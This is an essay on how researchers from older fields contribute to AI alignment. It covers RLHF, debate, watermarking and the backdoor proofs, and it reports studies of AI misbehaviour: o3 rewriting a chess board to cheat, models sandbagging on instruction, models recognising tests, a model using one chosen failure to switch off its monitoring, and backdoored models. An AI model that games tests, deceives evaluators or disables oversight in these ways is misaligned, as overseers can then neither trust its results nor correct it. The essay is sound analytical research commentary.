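# Bringing Established Research Methods to AI Alignment, or Starting a New Agenda

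## What established researchers bring to AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. The field is young, and many of its best-known researchers first became known for work in statistics, theoretical computer science or other branches of machine learning. Each had to decide how much of that earlier work to bring to alignment.

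Suppose a professor has spent twenty years on one technique. Her reputation rests on it and her students are halfway through their theses, but she has concluded that AI safety matters more than her next paper. She can apply her technique to a safety problem, or she can choose the safety problem first and use whatever methods it needs, including ones she would have to invent or learn from her own students.

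Funders have made it fairly easy for established researchers to apply their methods to alignment. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project. UK AISI arranged the research agenda as questions for particular disciplines, so a complexity theorist, for example, could go straight to the open questions in her field and, while the fund was open, apply for money to work on them. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a notice to users of the Lean proof assistant, wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people new to it. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

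### Methods, standards, failures and questions

An established researcher knows a formal method, her field's standards of evidence, its known failures, and the questions that people in it find interesting. She can bring any of these to alignment without the others, though people seldom notice that they have this option.

A formal method is a body of definitions and theorems, or an algorithm with known properties, that turns one kind of input into one kind of answer. One example is computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks theorists for guarantees about schemes in which humans or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. Fit is how far a method's assumptions and outputs match what the safety problem requires, and here it looks promising because complexity theorists have long studied a weak verifier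 who questions a powerful prover that it cannot trust.

Standards of evidence are the rules a field uses to decide whether to accept a claim, such as requiring control conditions and a null hypothesis (the default explanation that the data must rule out). *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) applies such rules to research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share. In one study it examines, researchers instructed models to get questions about hazardous knowledge wrong, found that the models did so, and warned evaluators about models that hide their abilities. The experiment cannot distinguish strategic underperformance from obedience. In another, researchers reported how often models cheated at chess against a strong engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues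 accept as cheating, but the researchers also counted moves that were merely unexpected, which could include blunders.

Established researchers also know specific ways in which people in their field have fooled themselves. In the 1970s Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He recorded every session, and when he watched the videos he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Psychologists already knew this error from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was taking its cue from its trainer's breathing. With that history in mind, Summerfield and colleagues re-examined a famous story about OpenAI's GPT-4, which supposedly set out to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and posed as a blind person to get help with a CAPTCHA. They pointed out that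 a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and that a researcher, not the model, had done the browsing.

That paper borrows standards and cautionary tales from ape research, but not its research questions. This kind of rigour takes time, though. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that three months of conference review is like three years at the pace of frontier AI.

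A field's list of interesting questions is harder to leave behind, because referees, prizes and students' theses all depend on it. A legacy question is one that a researcher pursues because her old field cared about it, whether or not safety depends on the answer. Drift is the gradual return of a safety programme to legacy questions, and it can happen without anyone making a bad decision. The researcher starts with a safety worry, simplifies it until her method applies, publishes where colleagues understand the method, and improves on her own result because that is the usual next step. After three papers, the original worry appears only in the introductions.

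When an alignment problem is vague, a newcomer who defines it will tend to do so in a way that suits her own tools. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a statement for UK AISI that the goals of alignment may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take a great deal of research. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly recommends defining subproblems better so that senior researchers find it easier to try working on them, but whoever writes the definitions also decides which tools will suit them.

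Something like drift may have happened across the field. *Diary of a Doomer*, a professor's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, recalls that mainstream researchers took up alignment because its methods proved useful for language models, while many of the conceptual problems stayed unsolved. One participant's memory is weak evidence about the motives of thousands of researchers. Still, senior researchers would make any such drift stronger, partly because their students take up their questions. When the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson moved into safety work, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety* thought that his reputation might be worth more than his research, and added that researchers often bring their graduate students.

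### How developers make a language model

Most of the safety problems in question now concern language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The number that this procedure lowers is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes it as

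$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

where θ stands for the parameters, x for a text of T tokens from the training data D, and x with the subscript "<t" for everything before position t. A true next token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6.

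Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. Lambert gives a large pretrained model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a plant-breeding convention and facts about the 2009 calendar. A model with further training gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) accounts for much of that difference. Developers first fine-tune the model on example questions and answers, anywhere from thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), itself an attempt to carry an older field's method over. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these choices they train a second network,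 the reward model, to give every answer a score r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

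A reward function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and developers train or design an agent to maximise the score. A reward model is a reward function learned from data instead of written by hand. Pretraining compares predictions with existing text, whereas a reward function scores text the model has just produced, so training can settle on outputs that score well for reasons nobody intended. For example, raters tend to like longer answers, so models grew wordy, and two popular evaluations had to be corrected for length. In a newer form of training, developers replace the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. This removes the rater but works only where such a check exists.

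Two more terms come from probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to hypotheses before looking at the data, and a posterior is the set of probabilities after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here H is a hypothesis and D the data.

### What alignment asks that ordinary machine learning does not

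Researchers in ordinary machine learning have a good way to establish trust in a model. They test it on data held back from training and expect similar performance on similar data in use. Alignment requires behaviour that holds even where this method fails.

RLHF breaks down when the system is more capable than its overseers, because it relies on people judging which of two answers is better. If the judges cannot follow the answers, as with long proofs or large programs, they pick the one that looks better, and training rewards that appearance whether or not the answer is correct.

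It also breaks down when the system could be deceiving its overseers. UK AISI contrasts this case with learning theory, the mathematics of when a model that did well on examples will do well on new ones. Learning theorists can often guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε, and they treat the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model could choose when to fail. If ε is one in a million, random failure over a million actions means about one mistake, probably on something trivial. A model that chooses when to fail could use that one failure to switch off its own monitoring.

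Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model may be able to recognise them, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer starts with a 10% probability that a model would sabotage its work if it could get away with it, and then sees it behave well in 100 tests. If a saboteur would slip up in 5% of tests, its chance of passing all 100 is about 0.6%, and the overseer's probability of sabotage should fall below 0.1%. If a saboteur can recognise every test and behave well in it, good results are equally likely whether or not the model is a saboteur, so the probability stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

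Parts of that second case have already appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence that models can tell testing from deployment, and that they can learn to hide their plans for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a test. By August 2026 reward hacking had become a leading concern among people who build evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Summerfield and colleagues object to the claim that a model "knows" it is under evaluation, because the study they criticise had only asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Their objection to the word is fair, but the arithmetic requires only that behaviour differ between tests and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the present evidence insufficient to say whether any of this will lead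 to a loss of human control.

### Four examples and four questions

The following sections return to four cases in which established researchers brought a method to AI alignment. The year in each row is when people listed there published their first main paper on using the method for safety.

| Old method | Safety use | People | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour | Assistance games, in which a machine tries to serve a goal that only the human knows | Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2016 |
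| Causal and probabilistic modelling | Scientist AI, a proposed system built on a predictor with no goals of its own | Yoshua Bengio | 2025 |
| Influence functions: estimating how a result would shift if one data point changed | Training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour | Roger Grosse | 2023 |
| Adversarial robustness: defending classifiers against inputs that an attacker has altered | Research on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its safety training was meant to prevent | Zico Kolter, Nicholas Carlini | 2023 |

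These efforts differ in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on Scientist AI, 30 to 60 on data attribution, and more than 100 on safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough.

The same four questions apply to each case. They serve only to compare the cases on equal terms and do not come from a published source.

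An established method may answer a different question from the one that matters for safety. The formula inside the reward model, for example, was devised by statisticians in the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons, and it does that well. But safety depends on whether an answer is true and harmless, which even a precise ranking of people's preferences doesn't measure.

Some assumptions of established methods fail in AI alignment, such as learning theory's assumption that failures are random. A method can still be useful when one of its assumptions fails, because some theorems hold with weaker conclusions and some assumptions can be repaired. The main question is whether the conclusion needed for safety depends on the assumption that failed.

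One test of a research project is whether its results would change what a developer does about a dangerous model. A developer can delay a release, retrain, remove data, restrict access or add monitoring. A researcher can apply the test by imagining that the project succeeds completely and asking which of these someone would do differently. The study of models under orders to fail does poorly on this test, because a developer can't tell from its results whether a model without such orders would do the same.

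One test of a research question is whether the researcher would have chosen it if she didn't already know the method. Most people will say they would, so her conduct is better evidence, such as whether she has ever dropped a line of work because safety turned out not to depend on it, or picked up a tool from outside her field. Choosing a question because it suits her method can still be justified. A complexity theorist may reasonably take a complexity question because few others can, and if the answer would change what a developer does, her reasons for choosing it hardly matter. A legacy question is one she would never have chosen without the method and whose answer would change nothing.

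## The case for carrying existing methods over

The case for carrying a method over to alignment has four premises. Some safety problems have the same mathematical form as problems that older fields study. A method takes years to master. Established fields have standards of proof and experiment that alignment needs. Familiar methods make it easier for other researchers to join. The first premise matters most, because the other three are little use to a researcher whose method fits no safety problem.

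### Safety problems in a familiar form

In 2016, most arguments about dangerous AI concerned hypothetical superintelligences, and machine-learning researchers who found them convincing still had no experiments to run. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues tried to change that in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined an office cleaning robot, asked how it could cause harm by accident, and connected each answer to existing research.

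| Problem | What the robot might do | Related research |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room | Penalties that steer a learner away from extreme solutions |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one | Economists' work on targets that people learn to game |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check every item | Learning from a few labelled examples |
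| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on a power socket | Reinforcement learning that avoids risk |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | Adapting a model to new kinds of data |

For the oversight problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training an agent that earns a reward at every step but sees the reward at only a few of them. Anyone with a standard simulated task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, could try this and measure how much the missing feedback hurt performance.

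But the robot only makes mistakes and follows its instructions too literally. None of the five problems requires a system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it, so a researcher could make steady progress on all five without studying the case that worries alignment researchers most.

Formal verification has a similar gap. A verification expert proves that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. Nobody has written a specification for "does not manipulate people", and better techniques for proving things about neural networks will not produce one. Supporters of carrying the method over can respond by claiming less for it. UK AISI's invitation to verification researchers, in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), suggested hardening the ordinary software on which safety depends and putting the mathematics of safety results into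 a form that a computer can check, neither of which needs a definition of good behaviour.

### How a weak judge can check a strong debater

Complexity theory is a closer match. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. They wanted a way to supervise answers the judge could not check alone.

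A board game illustrates why this could work. Suppose a judge has to decide whether White can force a win. A judge working alone would have to examine every line of play, and there are far too many. Suppose instead that one debater claims White can force a win and plays White, while the other plays Black. If the claim is true, White has a good answer to everything Black tries, and if it is false, Black can refute it. With perfect players, the judge only needs to look at the final board of one game.

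A judge with limited time who reads one expert's written proof can settle problems in the class NP, where every true answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. In the same way, if one debater defends an argument of a million steps, the opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half does, and after twenty rounds the judge has a single step to check.

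Irving and colleagues tried a toy version of debate with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% on pixels the debaters chose.

Real debaters are not perfect. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debates between people in 2020 and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which half contains the mistake, so the halving trick fails.

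In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the game to deal with another unrealistic assumption, that the honest debater has practically unlimited computing power. In 2025, with Irving now at UK AISI, they published prover-estimator debate, which addresses the hidden flaw. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the game continues on that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong in a particular direction, so it doesn't need to find the flaw.

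Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, once both players have settled on their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. UK AISI acknowledges that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and that the argument needs several independent pieces of evidence so that one small error does not flip the conclusion. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, which UK AISI suspects is unavoidable. On questions with no perfect answer, the debate could end with any outcome. A player might also hold back its best argument so that training never reinforces that argument.

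Debate is good evidence for the first premise. Complexity theorists recognised the form of the problem, and when the first version failed, they could state why and repair part of it. But debate has not yet changed how companies train their largest models. Irving has since co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, whose launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, concedes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has managed to affect deep learning at the frontier. Its founders blame a lack of scale, and a funder seems to agree. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. According to the summary *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving also expects negative results to be useful, because proof of a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down or ruling out an unsafe training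 procedure.

### Skills that take years to learn

Learning to design a game like prover-estimator debate takes longer than a summer. An expert knows which definitions are too strong to satisfy and which step of a proof is likely to break, and she has never written most of this down. If she retrains as a machine-learning engineer, she competes with much younger people who are better at it, and studies of scientists who change field have found a measurable penalty. Two years of retraining is also feasible only if she expects dangerous systems to be far enough away, such as in twenty years rather than within three.

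When Scott Aaronson began working with OpenAI in 2022, he looked for a problem that suited his existing skills. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), a talk posted on his blog, he describes weekly calls with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Sutskever approved of his concrete projects but said he really wanted the mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, and told his audience that it is hard to make progress on questions that big.

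His main project was a watermark for text. Normally a program draws the next token at random, so that each candidate i comes up with the probability p that the model gives it. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a secret rule. For each candidate token, a cryptographic function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

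$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Averaged over keys, this rule picks each token with exactly its proper probability p, so readers notice nothing. This is because −ln(r)/p follows an exponential distribution with rate p, and the chance that token i has the smallest such value is its own p. The token with the smallest −ln(r)/p also has the largest value in the formula.

Anyone with the key can recompute r for every token in a text and add up ln(1/(1 − r)). In ordinary text each token contributes 1 on average. Where the model had two equally likely choices, the watermark raises the average to 1.5. Over 400 such tokens the total would be about 600, compared with 400, give or take about 20, for ordinary text. Where only one token is likely, the watermark has almost no effect on the choice, so the average stays near 1.

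An expert in pseudorandomness could solve this problem quickly, and a developer could then switch the watermark on. The watermark shows whether an AI system wrote a text, which helps against cheating and propaganda, but it doesn't address what a very capable system would try to do. Because of his skills, Aaronson worked on a useful problem about misuse instead of Sutskever's question.

OpenAI never released Aaronson's watermark for ChatGPT while he worked there. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that in a company survey nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Aaronson had also warned that people could remove the watermark by asking another model to reword the text. Google used a related scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models and described it in Nature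 that October. So the method worked, and the obstacle at OpenAI was largely commercial.

Mastery of established methods may also become less scarce. Irving thinks theoretical work could be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. Someone with a good safety question could then use a method without having mastered it. Resolution still plans to hire excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, presumably because people will still need to decide which theorems are worth proving.

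### Standards of proof and experiment

Established fields have methods for proving that something can't be done. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and colleagues considered a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client and hides a backdoor in it, so that a secret change to an input alters the model's answer. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a client who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs has no practical way to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. A client who understands this result will focus more on who trains the model than on testing it.

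Psychologists can offer a different kind of rigour. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* starts from the fact that the people whose judgements serve as training signals have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Suppose five raters are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If a shared bias makes them all err on the same cases, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes them look reliable. UK AISI's complexity theorists report that human biases correlate strongly across judges, so adding raters helps less than it seems to.

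High standards slow work down, and they also favour questions that a field can answer to its own satisfaction. Goldwasser and colleagues could prove their theorem because they assumed a human adversary with a secret key. A model that picked up a bad goal during ordinary training has no such adversary, so the theorem doesn't settle whether testers could catch it. Still, a proof states its assumptions, and a reader can see where it stops applying. With informal arguments about what advanced systems will do, finding the hidden assumption often takes most of the effort.

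### Getting other researchers to join

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that a new OpenAI team would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Their recruiting argument was that this was fundamentally a machine-learning problem and that great machine-learning experts, including those not yet working on alignment, would be critical to solving it. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants and told applicants they needed no experience in the field.

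The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Collin Burns and colleagues, is the kind of work one would expect from such recruits. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system, and the team trained the large model on the small one's flawed labels. With some changes to the training, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Any machine-learning group could understand the experiment and repeat it on smaller models, but it gave the large model no incentive to deceive its supervisor.

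The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that it had never received the promised computing power. In its 2025 review, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The recruiting argument may have been sound, but the experts who acted on it depended on one company's priorities.

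In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue for a broader definition of AI safety. They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of practical safety work on current systems, including on adversarial robustness and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They argue that tying AI safety to human extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a distorted picture, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of extinction. But a broader definition can make the field look larger without leading more people to work on its hardest problems. A paper on an image classifier's mistakes would count as safety work whether or not it helped anyone supervise a system more capable than they are.

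Around 2020 an advocate of academic research tried to estimate how much of it helps with alignment anyway. The calculation starts with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who, on a rough count, worked on AI. It then multiplies by the share of their work that bears on very advanced systems:

$$R = (C \times O \times L) + (S \times L)$$

C is the share of work on making AI more capable, O is the fraction of that work that also helps short-term safety, S is the share aimed directly at short-term safety, and L is the fraction of short-term safety work that carries over to advanced systems. With 90,000 researchers and invented values of 90% for C, 5% for O, 2% for S and 10% for L, R is 0.65%, or 585 people. The advocate counted such work as 80% less useful than deliberate alignment research, which leaves the equivalent of 117 people, about as many as one 2019 survey of dedicated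 safety work covered. If L is 1%, the result falls to 12 people. Nobody has measured L, and the advocate later decided that the numbers were wrong but still considered the argument sound.

Commenters disputed the discount. One thought that researchers dedicated to safety had done about 70% of the valuable work. Another would not have been surprised if work done without the danger in mind lost anywhere from 10% to 98% of its usefulness. The advocate had also counted senior researchers as academia's great advantage, because the dedicated safety community had too few people who could train juniors. A commenter replied that senior academics might not have useful advice on how to do safety research, and that most of those supervising safety students seemed to lack good ideas about long-term alignment. That was one person's impression and is now several years old, but it is plausible, because a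 supervisor can teach a student to write correct proofs without being able to tell which theorems matter.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project tries to supply the missing judgement by having safety researchers write the questions. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks economists which incentives would lead strategic AI agents to behave well, and its *Learning Theory* asks why a model with low training loss can act unsafely in another setting.

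According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants explain more clearly how their work would improve safety. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop scaling.

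In some of the grants, the method closely matches the safety question. Ben Van Roy, a Stanford professor, will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study the rules and incentives around deployed systems, including what changes when a designer can make an agent forget, which economists can't do with human subjects. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) will study how models detect that they are being tested.

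Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford looks more like a case of starting with a method and then looking for a use. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The grant will pay for tests of whether the algorithm works at a meaningful scale, and whether that predictability lets a developer steer training towards aligned solutions. If it doesn't, the safety case for the algorithm largely disappears, but the team will have tested the link between the method and alignment, which a drifting programme would not do.

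*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes a deliberate focus on areas that the safety community underrates. But UK AISI, the funder, also acknowledges that some areas, such as debate, get more detail because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. A newcomer who follows the most developed questions will therefore partly be following UK AISI's earlier research.

It is too early to judge the results. UK AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, and the ELLIS funding runs for two years. On its agenda page, UK AISI promised a new round for summer 2026, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It expects to offer other academic grants.

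## The case for starting from the alignment problem

UK AISI's fund is based on the assumption that specialists can do useful alignment work once safety researchers have put the problem into the terms of their own fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, disagrees. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that paying "legible geniuses from other fields" $5 million each would not produce great alignment work.

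Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and the independent researcher John Wentworth have each made part of the case for choosing the safety question first. They argue that the hardest parts of alignment belong to no existing field, so nobody arrives with the right tools. Researchers move towards problems where they can make visible progress. Without quick feedback, neither they nor their funders can tell useful work from irrelevant work. A distinguished record in another field is therefore a poor guide to what someone will achieve in alignment.

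### A field without a shared paradigm

These writers call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science is organised around a paradigm, a set of achievements that its members accept as models for further work. Physicists who share a paradigm agree on which questions are open and what an answer looks like. Most of them spend their careers on what Kuhn called puzzles, problems that a competent person can expect to solve. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools disagree about the basics and each writer has to start from the foundations. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when some thought light was particles given off by objects and others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye.

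Yudkowsky thinks this is why scientific training is poor preparation for alignment. An established researcher has spent years on puzzles that her field had already judged solvable, and in alignment nobody has the authority to tell her which problems matter. Kuhn similarly wrote that a paradigm can cut scientists off from socially important problems that they can't turn into puzzles, which is close to the worry about legacy questions. But he also thought the founders of new paradigms were almost always very young or very new to the field, and a senior complexity theorist who moves into alignment is at least new to it.

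Even people who reject the danger from AI agree that alignment has no common foundation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies it. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, wrote that he had hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and then speed up. He now considers that hope basically dead, because he thinks the field has started to settle on a shared approach built around the wrong problems.

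### Aiming a system at anything

Soares has described most fully what the right problems would be. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argued that the hard parts of alignment are much more technical than moral. He worries less about deciding what goals to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, than about getting it to pursue any chosen goal at all.

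Nate Soares's main concern is what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities start to grow quickly and its good behaviour does not keep up. He compares it with human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented birth control once they became generally capable. Much of their later ability came from culture and textbooks, which change far faster than genes, so selection had little chance to correct their goals. Similarly, an AI system might behave well throughout training, then gain new abilities through its own reasoning, with no process keeping its goals in line.

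Soares illustrates the difficulty with an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its builders could define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and would not have to settle any moral question or make the system accept correction. He thinks nobody knows how to build even this system so that it keeps its goal after a sharp left turn.

In *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Soares (2022) considered whether each of about a dozen research plans would solve this problem if it worked. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that this was the diamond problem again, except that "truth" is much harder to define than "diamond". Another was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which researchers train a second system to report what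 the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scanners might decode a monkey's vision quite well but would be useless once one species began to do topology.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had the plan closest to established machine learning, starting with image classifiers. They wanted a classifier to notice when its training examples fit more than one interpretation, and they hoped to extend the technique to more capable systems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that a cautious image classifier and a safe AGI are different problems, just as a safe bridge and a safe elevator are. Soares, also of MIRI, thought that asking people to label unclear cases was worth doing but had little to do with aiming an AGI at a particular goal.

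Soares did endorse interpretability, though he thought most people in it were aiming at much easier targets than he would like. He also praised Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. He doubted the idea but said it would solve a big part of the problem if it were true. His overall complaint was that the problem is only normally hard and almost nobody is working on it.

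Soares is less persuasive about established researchers than about the field in general. Most of the plans he rejected came from people who already worked on alignment. He wrote most of his objections as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and admitted that he had checked few of them with the researchers themselves. Several of the researchers replied that he had misread their work.

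People who start from the problem also disagree about what the problem is. Paul Christiano, who led the original work on ELK, published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. In the comments under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one critic of Wentworth inferred that most people must be wrong about which parts are hard, so a researcher who insists on working on the hard part may spend years on an irrelevant one. Another rejected the comparison with evolution because developers build machine-learning models in a very different way. A researcher who chose her question because of the sharp left turn will have wasted her effort if it never comes, just like one who never left her old field's questions.

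Older methods can still be useful even if the hardest parts of alignment belong to no existing field. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He explained in the comments that people usually find a way into the hard problems by noticing an analogy with something they already know and borrowing tools from it. These people are still carrying over a method, but they have looked at the safety problem first and know enough methods to choose between them.

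### Why easy problems attract researchers

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are like the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth explains how this could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field with short grants. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. In another version, she stays until she burns out or her funders see that she has produced nothing. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he continues, although it is hard to measure whether his work makes catastrophe less likely. As this happens to many researchers, the field fills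 with people working on whatever gives visible results. Wentworth notes that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones, since this process doesn't select for or against that.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that 50 people a year start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Suppose also that 80% of those working on hard problems give up each year, compared with 20% of those working on easy ones. The groups stop growing when as many people leave as join, at about 63 people on hard problems and 250 on easy ones. Four-fifths of the field then works on easy problems, even though half of all newcomers choose hard ones.

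Wentworth adds a second cause, which he calls flinching away. His third graduate, Carol, sees that an AI system could tamper with its sensors and make a disaster look like success. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by calling the easier version a useful step. One commenter doubted that this happens, because alignment researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another said that five years earlier people had openly admitted to choosing easier problems because they needed to earn a living.

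Neither explanation applies only to established researchers. Alice, Bob and Carol have no old field to return to, and ELK and debate are both agendas that alignment researchers invented. Wentworth's argument implies that people who start afresh will also drift towards easy problems, and may do so faster because they depend on short grants. A tenured professor can go several years without results, so she could stay on a hard problem for longer than Alice. But her method gives her something to publish almost at once, so she could easily end up like Bob, only better funded. The argument supports choosing hard problems, but it does not show that she should give up her methods to do so.

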